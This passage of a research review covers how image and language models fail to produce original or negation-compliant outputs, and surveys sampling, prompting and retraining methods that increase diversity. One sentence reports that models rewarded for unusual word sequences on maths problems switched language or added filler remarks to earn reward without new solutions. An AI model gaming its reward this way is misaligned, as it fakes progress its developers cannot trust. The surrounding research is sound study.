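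Janus-Pro-7B did best on single negated statements, getting 54.8% right, while FLUX.2-klein-9B got 29.0%. FLUX.2-klein-9B was much better at ordinary requests, with 72.8% against Janus-Pro-7B's 55.2%, so a generator that is good at including what users ask for is not necessarily good at leaving things out.

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, paired each prompt that negated something with one that asked for it, such as a road without an ambulance and a road with one. When people checked pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, they still saw the negated thing in 87.3% of those made from negated prompts. This rate covers negated states and relations, such as an "unopened" plant, as well as simple objects.

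The researchers scored all six generators in the study automatically. The score is how strongly the unwanted thing appeared under the ordinary prompt minus how strongly it appeared under the negated one, and a perfect score is 1. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three models with downloadable weights averaged 0.027. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image did about as well as GPT-Image-1.5, while Midjourney v7 was no better than the downloadable models.

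These scores probably understate how well all the models did, because two of the three automatic judges detected almost no difference between the paired pictures. The models' ranking is more informative than the size of their scores, but people did not check the pictures from GPT-Image-1.5 or Gemini.

The models rarely inverted a negation, which would mean showing the thing only when the prompt excluded it. Naming the thing could still make it more likely to appear. The ordinary prompts asked for the ambulance, so the study compares a ban with a request, as many white-bear experiments on people do. A better baseline would be a prompt for an empty country road that doesn't mention an ambulance.

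### Familiar characters from generic descriptions

A user can also get a famous character without naming it. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 well-known characters, such as Batman and Pikachu. The words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. The model Playground v2.5 produced about 60% of the characters when given their names, and about 48% when given 60-word descriptions that left out the names.

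Luxi He and colleagues also tested prompts made of keywords that often occurred alongside a character's name in LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. Five such keywords produced nearly as many characters as the full description, and 20 produced more. Keywords chosen from text-only collections were generally less effective, which suggests that the model had learned to connect ordinary words with particular characters from image captions.

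The researchers then tried to prevent the characters from appearing even when the user named them. One method used GPT-4 to rewrite the prompt as a more generic description, and another added a negative prompt. The table shows how many of the 50 characters Playground v2.5 still produced, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4V judging the pictures.

| Negative prompt | Prompt with the character's name | Rewritten prompt |
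|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting the prompt more than halved the number of copyrighted characters in the images, but it often failed because the new description kept the features that identify a character. The rewritten prompt for Mario, for example, still mentioned a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Negative prompts helped when they used specific names and keywords, but the general negative prompt "Copyrighted character" did not.

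The best combination also worked on the other models that He and colleagues tried, reducing the count from 33.0 to 1.7 on Stable Diffusion XL. The pictures still matched the general request, such as a cartoon mouse, about as well as before. But it requires someone to know which character to avoid, and a user who asks for an original video-game plumber and has never seen Mario wouldn't know what to put in the negative prompt.

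All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the counts don't measure how often 2026 generators produce famous characters from generic descriptions.

### Clocks at ten past ten

A more recent test uses clocks. Advertisements usually show watches at 10:10, and image generators have long tended to draw that time whatever the user requests. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) reports that 26.2% of 1,000 clocks generated by Flux.1 showed 10:10, although the prompts asked for various times.

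In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image models for pictures of three clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 most current models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The share of individual clocks showing 10:10 fell from 74% to 25%, so the models responded to the request, but all three clocks were right in only 34% of the pictures. Describing the position of each hand in words did no better, at 30%. Adding a simple drawing of the correct clock faces to that description raised the figure to 75%.

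The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 with no time requested (of 27) | Pictures fully correct with times in digits (of 9) | Pictures fully correct with description and drawing (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 | 7 | 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 9 |
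| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 3 |

GPT 2.5 and Seedream 5 Pro essentially no longer have the problem, at least for these three times written in digits. A second version of GPT 2.5 was also right every time. Flux.2 Max and MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at 10:10 unless they were given the drawing.

A strong default does not by itself explain these failures. Seedream 5 Pro drew almost every clock at 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, but it drew every requested time correctly when the prompt gave the times in digits. Ideogram 4.5 seldom drew 10:10 but never got all three requested times right from written instructions alone. Its difficulty seems to be turning a written time into hand positions, rather than departing from a default. In an earlier trial, some models printed the requested time on the clock face and left the hands at 10:10.

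The drawing may have helped partly by making the clocks plainer and therefore easier to draw. AI models also read the clocks, although two of them agreed on 96% of the clock faces in the main study.

Cazzaniga tested only clocks, but mentions that generators are also known for failing to draw a wine glass filled to the brim. A model that can set a clock correctly may still be unable to draw the full glass. The clock results also don't show that the best models now obey bans, and neither of the 2026 negation benchmarks included GPT 2.5 or Seedream 5 Pro.

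### Loops of pictures and captions

The experiments so far test single requests. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) studied what happens when models keep working from each other's output. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, a second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers ran 100 deliberately varied starting prompts at seven LLaVA temperatures each, which gave 700 runs of 100 rounds.

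The subject usually changed completely. In one run, a prime minister studying papers became people reading in a library and then a luxurious red room. A clustering program sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, including lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music". Temperature affected how much the descriptions changed from round to round, but the same themes appeared at every setting.

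The claim that all the runs reached nearly identical pictures is too strong. Some of the 12 groups are broad, such as natural landscapes and animals, and a clustering program will find groups in almost any collection. Clustering the starting prompts the same way would show how much of the grouping arose during the runs.

The study tests drift, not compliance with requests for originality, because neither model was asked for anything new. LLaVA's only task was to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms". That wording may have encouraged dramatic lighting and grand buildings, and the 50-word limit forced LLaVA to leave out details that could have kept a picture distinctive.

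The captions seem to matter more than the image generator. Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with all 16 combinations of four image generators and four captioning models, running each combination 40 times, and again found clusters of similar pictures. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed between rounds, while the image generator explained 0.2%.

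Other models can drift in other directions. In an example from *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 began with a beach game and by the tenth round were producing crowds in long cloaks beneath a sky of glowing shapes. Hintze and colleagues used older image generators. The evidence on newer ones comes from a different kind of loop, in which users feed a model's pictures back to it directly, without captions. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2026) reports that the model's pictures gained noise, stray lines and smudges within a few rounds of this. These losses of quality don't show whether a newer model would also end up drawing lighthouses.

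## Trials of sampling and prompting procedures

Users can change a model's sampling procedure or the prompt without retraining the model. Most trials of these methods measure diversity by comparing many answers to one prompt. Few measure whether a single answer is new, and most of the prompts contain no mention of originality.

### Temperature

Raising the temperature adds variety whether or not the user asks for it. Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and has three possible next words:

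| Temperature | River | Thief | Moth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| 5 | 48% | 30% | 22% |

Even at a temperature of 5, well above the usual maximum of 2, nearly half of the metaphors would still be about a river. Temperature also affects every later token. If it raised the chance of a senseless token from 0.1% to 2%, the chance of writing 100 tokens without one would fall from 90% to 13%.

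In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2, and people rated some of the stories. Higher temperatures correlated weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence, or how hard the stories were to follow. Temperature made no difference to how well the sentences connected or how typical the texts were as stories. The study used one prompt and one older model, and the software sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens, which may have weakened the effect of the highest temperatures.

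Later tests also found small effects. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports no discernible link between temperature and convergent creativity, which usually means meeting the demands of a task rather than producing something new. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different answers a set contains, from 1 for ten identical answers to 10 for ten completely unlike ones. They counted only answers with at least 95% of the average quality of ordinary answers to the same prompt.

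Raising the temperature of GPT-OSS 120B from 1 to 1.5 increased its score from 2.62 to 3.06 on chat requests and from 6.26 to 6.32 on stories. At a temperature of 5, with each token drawn from the 20 most likely, the score for stories was 0.03 because almost none passed the quality check. Users can't change the temperature of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 when these models reason before answering.

### Asking for a list

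If a user asks for 50 answers in one conversation instead of sending the prompt 50 times in separate conversations, the model's input for each new answer includes the earlier ones, so it can avoid repeating them.

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers per prompt from 18 models with downloadable weights. They asked for one answer at a time, two at a time, or as many as possible in a single reply. For a model picked at random, the average number of distinct answers rose from 13.7 to 18.3 to 27.8 across the three methods, while average quality, scored by a reward model, fell from 4.9 to 4.5 to 3.7. On another set of prompts, answers in the long lists were about two-thirds shorter than answers given one at a time. Quality also declined towards the end of a list, so a longer list doesn't necessarily give the user more good ideas.

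The model complies when asked for a list of different answers, but this method helps a single user more than a population of users. Lists from separate conversations can still resemble one another, and users who each take the first item may all end up with the usual answer.

### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling adds probabilities to the list. Zhang and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for the typicality bias that they blame for mode collapse. It works as follows:

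1. The user asks for several responses, often five, each with a numerical probability.
2. The user can also ask for unusual responses only, such as those with a probability below 0.10.
3. Software draws one response, or the user keeps them all.

The idea is that the typical answer to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, while the typical answer to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a varied set.

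Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, among other tasks, with models that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used 100 prompts for each creative task. For each prompt, they collected 30 answers and calculated the average embedding distance between them, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling | Verbalized sampling with reasoning |
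|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

Standard verbalized sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those requested one at a time. Asking for a plain list produced 59% to 89% of that gain. But when people rated pairs of stories from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), plain lists scored 2.76, barely above the 2.74 for single answers, while verbalized sampling scored 3.06. Asking for probabilities may therefore help more with stories than embedding-based measurements indicate.

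In one example, the researchers asked for a story that began "Without a goodbye". The ordinary prompt produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced stories in which a friend announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe goes out, and a disc jockey collapses in the middle of a dance.

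The gain in diversity was 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for their smaller versions. In a judge model's ratings, the standard method lowered quality somewhat, though less in the larger models. Two variants, in which the model reasoned first or gave its answers over several turns, improved quality in the larger models.

The method also worked at every stage of post-training that Zhang and colleagues tested. It kept the diversity of poems from the Tulu 3 models at around 30%, nearly three times what the ordinary prompt gave after preference training. The later models could evidently still produce much of the variety that ordinary prompts no longer drew out.

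### Independent tests

Geng and colleagues compared verbalized sampling with several other methods. The table shows their results for 256 answers per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8. The diversity columns give Vendi scores for the answers that passed the quality check.

| Method | Chat diversity | Chat answers that passed | Story diversity | Stories that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 1.84 | 94.8% | 5.53 | 79.5% |
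| Random string in the prompt | 2.89 | 97.7% | 6.14 | 97.0% |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.10 | 95.4% | 6.91 | 46.8% |
| Randomly chosen persona | 5.54 | 93.8% | 8.37 | 83.8% |
| Plain list | 7.87 | 88.7% | 5.65 | 19.0% |
| Plan with random choices | 13.12 | 79.5% | 11.84 | 97.8% |

Verbalized sampling more than doubled the variety of chat answers, but plain lists produced almost twice as much variety as verbalized sampling did. Verbalized sampling did better on stories, because most stories in the lists were too poor to count. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern. Geng and colleagues tuned the number of answers per list and collected far more answers than earlier studies had, and they suggest this may explain why lists did so well.

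Liu and colleagues also found that adding probabilities to a list gave similar or worse results. They scored a set of 50 answers by summing the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the highest possible total. On open-ended prompts, GPT-4o scored 11.0% with a plain list and 8.7% with probabilities.

*Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (Zhang, Xin and Zhong, 2026) reports the least favourable result for verbalized sampling. On NoveltyBench prompts, a judge model rated GPT-5-mini's answers slightly more diverse with verbalized sampling than without it (3.10 against 2.88 out of 10), but the number of distinct answers out of 20 fell from 15.3 to 9.8. Quality stayed the same.

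*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes tests of AI agents that operate computers. Models had to write varied versions of the test tasks, and a multi-turn version of verbalized sampling produced more variety than single requests did, especially with stronger models. Because the baseline was single requests, the gain may have come from letting the model see its earlier answers.

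Together, these tests support asking for several answers more strongly than they support asking for probabilities. Long stories are the main exception, but even there the number of stories per reply may matter as much as the probabilities.

### What the stated probabilities mean

Zhang and colleagues checked the probabilities against real text by asking for the names of US states. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often the names occur in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text (a KL divergence of 0.12, where 0 is a perfect match). When the researchers asked for a single state, the model answered California 95% of the time. Its answers were therefore much less varied than its stated probabilities implied.

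The probabilities the model states for its responses don't indicate what it would say if asked directly. In the researchers' coffee example, the model gave five jokes probabilities between 0.06 and 0.15. But when asked for just one joke, it told a different one, about a coffee that got mugged, five times out of five. For stories, the stated numbers can't be the probabilities of the exact texts. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, a particular 200-token story would come up less than once in a billion attempts. At best, a stated probability such as 0.07 indicates how common that kind of story is.

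Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers still became more varied as the researchers lowered the probability limit in the prompt from 1 to 0.001. The limit may simply work as an instruction to be unusual, which the model can follow without estimating probabilities accurately.

The way the final answer is drawn also affects its originality. If a model lists five metaphors for time and correctly states that 60% of such metaphors involve a river, a draw in proportion to the stated probabilities will return the river 60% of the time. An even draw would return it only 20% of the time, so it better suits a user who wants something original. Zhang and colleagues did not have to choose between these methods in their creative-writing trials because they kept all the answers.

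A random choice among options is better made by software than by the model. When Geng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to choose "at random" from a list of options it had written, it tended to choose from the middle. Having the model choose this way in their planning method cut the diversity of chat answers from 10.61 to 5.34.

### Random words and random strings

A user can make every prompt different instead of asking for variety. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, put an unrelated word or sentence before requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". They sent each of 100 requests 100 times to four models. A model that always gave the same list of actors would produce only ten different names in total.

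| Model | Different items, ordinary prompt | Different items, random word added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 35 |
| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 |
| Nova Pro | 31 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 |

Only the smallest model's answers changed much. With the random words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still typically filled its 1,000 places with just 18 different items. Adding ten words worked no better than adding one. The researchers also report a test with meaningless strings of letters, but its published figures are identical to those for random words, which may be a copying error. They noticed no loss of quality but did not measure quality. The user supplies all the variation in this method, since the prompt includes no instruction to use the word or to avoid common answers.

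In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) instead told the model to write a random string and use it to choose an answer. For example, a model could number three metaphors 0, 1 and 2 and write "k7R". The standard computer codes for these characters are 107, 55 and 82, which add up to 244. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so the model would use metaphor 1. This reduces the influence of the model's preferences among the metaphors, because they have little to do with how it writes strings.

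On choices with stated probabilities, such as a biased coin, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came close to the accuracy of a real random number generator. Misaki and Akiba also collected eight answers from DeepSeek-R1 to each of NoveltyBench's 100 handwritten prompts:

| Method | Distinct answers out of 8 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a diverse answer | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Temperature raised from 0.6 to 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
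| Reworded prompts | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Model's own random string | 6.19 | 5.92 |

The first row already includes a request for diversity, so the last row shows what the string adds. The string produced the most distinct answers, but the higher temperature had slightly better utility, a measure that combines variety with quality. The model usually listed some options and used the string to pick one. For creative prompts, it more often used the string several times to fill in separate parts of an answer. Using the string is closer to compliance than adding a random word, because the model has to carry out a procedure for choosing differently.

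The method did badly in the tests by Cheng Zhang and colleagues. With the random-string instructions, GPT-5-mini gave only 4.7 distinct answers out of 20 on NoveltyBench, compared with 15.3 for the ordinary prompt. They also estimated how much of the variation in the strings reached the answers of Qwen3-4B:

transmission = information that the answer carries about the string ÷ variation in the string

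The estimates were 0.003 and 0.006, where 0 means that the string had no effect. This ratio understates the effect of random strings, because a choice among eight ideas uses only three bits of information, while a string of 20 random letters and digits holds more than 100. But the answers were also less varied by the other measures, so the string probably had little effect.

Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may fail to do the arithmetic, which could explain the result for Qwen3-4B, though not necessarily the one for GPT-5-mini. They also found that a model may use only the first character of its string, and that character tends to be the same each time. At a temperature of 0, a model given the same prompt in separate conversations would write the same string in all of them. Geng and colleagues supplied the string from outside, which avoids the last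 problem, but the string added little variety to answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and almost none to those from GPT-5.5.

### Adding different views of the topic

A random word has nothing to do with the request, so a model can easily ignore it. *Multi-Novelty* (Lagzian, Anumasa and Liu, 2025) added relevant material instead. It used GPT-4o to write 50 different perspectives for each of ten prompts, then added one perspective to the prompt each time. Another version added written descriptions of related pictures from the web.

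With 100 answers per prompt, the average embedding distance between GPT-4o's answers rose from 0.10 to 0.31 with either written perspectives or pictures. The researchers also measured "novelty" as the share of answers that contained information missing from earlier ones, which is closer to diversity as defined here. As judged by GPT-4o, this share rose from 10.6% to 29.3% with written perspectives and to 42.6% with pictures. These shares are approximate, because GPT-4o was right only 66% to 70% of the time when the researchers tested its judgements on documents labelled by people.

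The added material made answers less relevant. GPT-4o's answers addressed the prompt 99.6% of the time without it, 92.6% with perspectives and 94.6% with pictures. For a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the rate fell from 91.8% to 53.9% with pictures. In one published example, the prompt asked about the meaning of true happiness and the added picture showed an outdoor concert. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote about raised hands and people recording on their phones, so the variety in its answer came from the web search that supplied the picture.

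### Planning with random choices

The most successful method in Geng and colleagues' comparison lets the model propose ideas and leaves the choice to software. For a story, it works as follows:

1. The model names four decisions that will shape the story, such as its setting and narrator.
2. It lists at least 32 options for the first decision, and software picks one at random.
3. It lists options for the next decision that fit the choices so far, and software picks again.
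4. After the last decision, it lists eight ideas for the whole story, and software picks one.
5. The model writes the story from these choices.

Each choice changes which options come next. Setting a story in ancient Rome could lead to gladiators or a conspiracy in the senate, which might never appear in a general list of story ideas. The diversity of Claude Opus 4.8's chat answers fell from 10.61 to 7.96 when the model had to make each decision independently, and to 7.61 when it listed complete plans instead.

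The full method raised the average quality of Claude's stories from 15.2 to 17.3 out of 20, as scored by a judge model, but on chat requests the share of valid answers fell from 95% to 80%. Each answer also takes about seven calls to the model instead of one. For stories, the instructions named the eight features, such as genre and tone, that the researchers later used to measure diversity. The other prompting methods used the same list, so the comparison is fair, but the gains in diversity might be smaller on features that the prompt doesn't name.

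Cheng Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which the model wrote 20 short outlines in one reply and then wrote a separate answer from each. On chat requests, a judge model's ratings of Qwen3-4B rose from 2.11 to 5.58 out of 10 for diversity and from 7.02 to 7.45 for quality. About 55% of the variation in the outlines carried over to the answers, by the same measure on which random strings had scored near zero.

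These results suggest that many repetitive answers come from how a model chooses rather than from a lack of alternatives. Claude Opus 4.8 could list dozens of settings for a story but kept returning to similar ones when it chose for itself. Models that are better at following instructions may therefore gain more from having choices made for them. Among five Qwen 3.5 models, the planning method produced more diversity on chat, stories and image descriptions as instruction-following ability rose. Ordinary sampling produced less diversity on chat and image descriptions as that ability rose.

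## Trials of retraining

Prompting and sampling procedures do not change the model, so each user has to know about and apply them. Developers can instead retrain a model to give more varied answers to ordinary prompts. This could help the many users who ask only once, but a model that always varies its answers may be no more responsive to the word "original" than it was before.

### Choosing a different pair of answers

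A common form of preference training is direct preference optimization, or DPO. For each prompt, developers take one answer that people or a reward model preferred, called the chosen answer, and one that did worse, called the rejected answer. Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) ÷ π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) ÷ π_ref(rejected)))

As before, π and π_ref are the probabilities under the new model and the reference model, and σ turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely than it was and the rejected one less likely. When a reward model scores the answers, developers usually use the highest-scoring one as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. If typical answers tend to score highest, training makes them even more common.

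Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept this loss and changed how they picked the pair. Suppose a model has written six metaphors about time:

| Metaphor | Reward score | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| A wide river | 10 | 40% |
| A thief in the night | 9 | 12% |
| A moth in a coat | 8 | 2% |
| An unpaid bill | 5 | 4% |
| A river that is time | 2 | 15% |
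| A spoon of Tuesdays | 0 | 1% |

Ordinary DPO would choose the wide river and reject the spoon of Tuesdays. The new method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. The developer sets a threshold, such as 30% of the range between the lowest and highest scores.
2. Answers within 30% of the top score (7 or more) form the chosen group, which here contains the wide river, the thief and the moth.
3. Answers within 30% of the bottom score (3 or less) form the rejected group, which contains the last two metaphors.
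4. The software picks the least probable answer in the chosen group, the moth, and the most probable one in the rejected group, "a river that is time".
5. Training raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second.

If training doubles the moth's probability and halves that of the bad river metaphor, the loss for this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.63 with β at 0.1. The wide river is neither the preferred nor the rejected answer, so this pair does not directly lower its probability. A threshold of 0% would give ordinary DPO. Developers can use word frequency or another model's judgement, instead of probability, to decide which answers are unusual.

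Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small post-trained model. For their first task, they used a single prompt to request "a random persona" with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed computer-readable format. They sampled each model 10,000 times. In the table, "online" means the training pairs came from the model's own latest answers, and the name counts are calculated from the published percentages.

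| Model | Valid answers | Different first names, approximately | Unique values, average of the three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.5% | 1,390 | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 255 | 1.2% |
| Online DPO | 100% | 1,160 | 8.5% |
| Online DivPO | 99.8% | 5,190 | 54.1% |

DivPO left the average quality score unchanged. Every valid persona counted as equally good on this task, so the method could reject a name just for being common. Before training, more than 10% of the personas were called Astrid. Afterwards, the most common names appeared at much more even rates. This is a large gain, but the researchers trained and tested the model on the same prompt, so the result doesn't show whether DivPO works on other tasks.

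In the second task, the models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The test used 1,000 titles not in the training data. With a threshold of 30%, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 11 of the 16 lists from the DPO model contained "witness". The DivPO model used "witness" once, and its most common word, "omniscient", appeared in only five lists.

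The gain shrank when the researchers had the original Llama model turn the lists into paragraph-long stories, 16 per title. Stories based on DivPO's lists contained 814 different words on average, compared with 708 for DPO's and 766 for the untrained model's. The number of different words is also a weak sign of how much the plots differ.

### Giving unusual stories more weight

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) trained models on human stories instead of a model's own answers. The stories came from an online forum where members post writing prompts, others reply with stories, and readers vote for the ones they like. They paired more popular stories with less popular ones for the same prompt, and multiplied each pair's loss by a weight that depended on how much the more popular story differed from the other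 stories for that prompt. If three of these popular stories had weights of 0, 0.5 and 2.5, the model would learn most from the third and nothing from the first.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B this way and sampled four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts from the forum. Their best model's stories were almost as varied in content as the human ones. The model scored only slightly lower on quality than GPT-4o did when told to make each story very different from its earlier ones. Even with that instruction, GPT-4o's stories were less varied than those of any retrained model, including the models trained without the weights. Much of the variety may therefore come from training on many human stories per prompt.

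Five of the researchers also compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them.

| Judgement | Weighted model against GPT-4o | Weighted model against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse set | 100% to 0% | 62% to 26% |
| Contains the best story | 68% to 24% | 50% to 34% |

The comparison with ordinary DPO is the better test of the weights because both models learned from the same stories. The difference in diversity was significant, although the judges agreed with one another only slightly. The difference in quality was not significant. The judges read summaries, which leave out the prose, so their judgements concern plots and ideas.

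In one example, the prompt was the line "You are king now," spoken to a trembling loved one. GPT-4o wrote four stories about a new leader's self-doubt. The weighted model wrote about a president who could not bring himself to kill, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child whose family hunts sea spirits, and a bear prince facing an arranged marriage. These stories are more varied, but at least two of the summaries have no obvious link to the prompt, so part of the added variety may come from following the prompt less closely.

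The method needs several stories per prompt. Quality fell when there were at most four, probably because too many winning stories had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the quality but lost some of the added diversity.

### Rewarding quality and diversity together

In reinforcement learning, which does not need fixed pairs, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DARLING, a method that multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, as judged by a small trained classifier.

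For example, suppose that a group of eight metaphors contains five rivers, two thieves and one moth:

| Metaphor | Quality | Share of the other answers that differ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.9 | 3 ÷ 7 | 0.39 |
| Thief | 0.8 | 6 ÷ 7 | 0.69 |
| Moth | 0.7 | 7 ÷ 7 | 0.70 |

The river would score higher on quality alone, but the moth scores slightly higher on the combined reward. If the moth later became as common as the river is here, its reward would fall to 0.30, so the method discourages any single answer from becoming the new favourite. DivPO's choice of pairs has a similar effect only if the developer keeps sampling new answers instead of fixing the pairs at the start.

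Li and colleagues trained two Llama assistants on 10,000 real user requests. They then counted the distinct answers each assistant gave on NoveltyBench. They also measured how often GPT-4o, as a judge, preferred each assistant's answers over a reference model's on a standard set of general requests.

| Model | Training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No further training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
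| | Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| | Quality × diversity | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No further training | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| | Quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| | Quality × diversity | 4.26 | 80.4% |

The smaller model's final count was barely above its original one, so the main benefit was preventing the loss of variety that quality-only training caused. The larger model became more varied than it had been originally. The gains also appeared on requests outside the training set, including a creative-writing test. However, the classifier that supplied the reward had learned from the same human labels as the one NoveltyBench uses for scoring, so any mistakes the two share would make the results look better than they are.

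One published example shows how such a mistake could matter. A user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets and added that they didn't need to hear the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with several lines of reasons. The suggestions were more varied, but including reasons went against the request. Li and colleagues still count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because those reasons differ.

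The choice of diversity measure affects what a model learns. When the researchers rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, the smaller model gave only 3.59 distinct answers. On mathematics problems, models trained with this reward often switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the question was, which produced new word sequences without a new solution.

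### Whether a new favourite replaces the old one

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Creative Priming* that a basic problem with rewarding successful answers is that a new answer becomes more common once training rewards it. To test this, they retrained Qwen3-8B with DARLING and with a reinforcement-learning version of Chung and colleagues' method, which multiplies quality by the average embedding distance from the other answers in the group. They also trained versions with an extra reward for distance from the original model's answers. The table shows results for 64 answers to each of NoveltyBench's 100 handwritten prompts.

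| Training | Average distance between answers (0–100) | Distinct answers out of 64 | Distance from the original model's answers (0–100) | Quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 18.1 | – | 90.5 |
| DARLING | 11.7 | 20.5 | 10.1 | 93.6 |
| DARLING, extra reward | 18.0 | 28.1 | 24.7 | 88.4 |
| Version of Chung's method | 26.0 | 37.1 | 14.1 | 87.5 |
| Version of Chung's method, extra reward | 34.0 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 77.3 |

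DARLING added little diversity here without the extra reward. The starting model, prompts and reward model all differed from those in Li and colleagues' experiment, so this was not an exact repeat.

The last row gives the clearest evidence on new favourites. When the researchers repeated that training with larger groups of answers per prompt, from 8 to 64, the model's answers moved further from the old ones (the distance rose from 25.6 to 33.5) but became more alike (the number of distinct answers fell from 33.4 to 24.5). Quality also fell, to 69.1. The model still gave more distinct answers than the original model, so its answers were less concentrated than before.

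The new answers may have shared a style as much as an idea. When asked what a time traveller notices first, the model trained with the version of Chung's method replied with one terse line about neon advertisements, while the DARLING model wrote a long analysis with numbered points and bold headings. Albalak and colleagues found the same habits across all the prompts. A change of format can put an answer far from the old ones on an embedding measure even if its content is ordinary.

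Outputs can also remain similar in ways that the usual measures miss. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall. Both became less varied during training, even with methods designed to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes this to hidden preferences for certain patterns in the training data, which training amplifies.

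### Training a model to write the instructions

In their own method, Albalak and colleagues left the model that answers the user unchanged and trained a second model to write a short piece of advice, called a primer, for each request. They rewarded primers that led to answers that were good, different from one another and far from the usual ones. The primers themselves also had to vary.

With Qwen3-8B as the answering model, this method gave 45.3 distinct answers out of 64, with a quality score of 85.7. The researchers also did a separate count of the distinct answers that were good enough and different enough from the original model's. Creative priming produced 22.8 of these per prompt, compared with 16.4 for DARLING and 7.6 for the version of Chung's method. All three used the extra reward.

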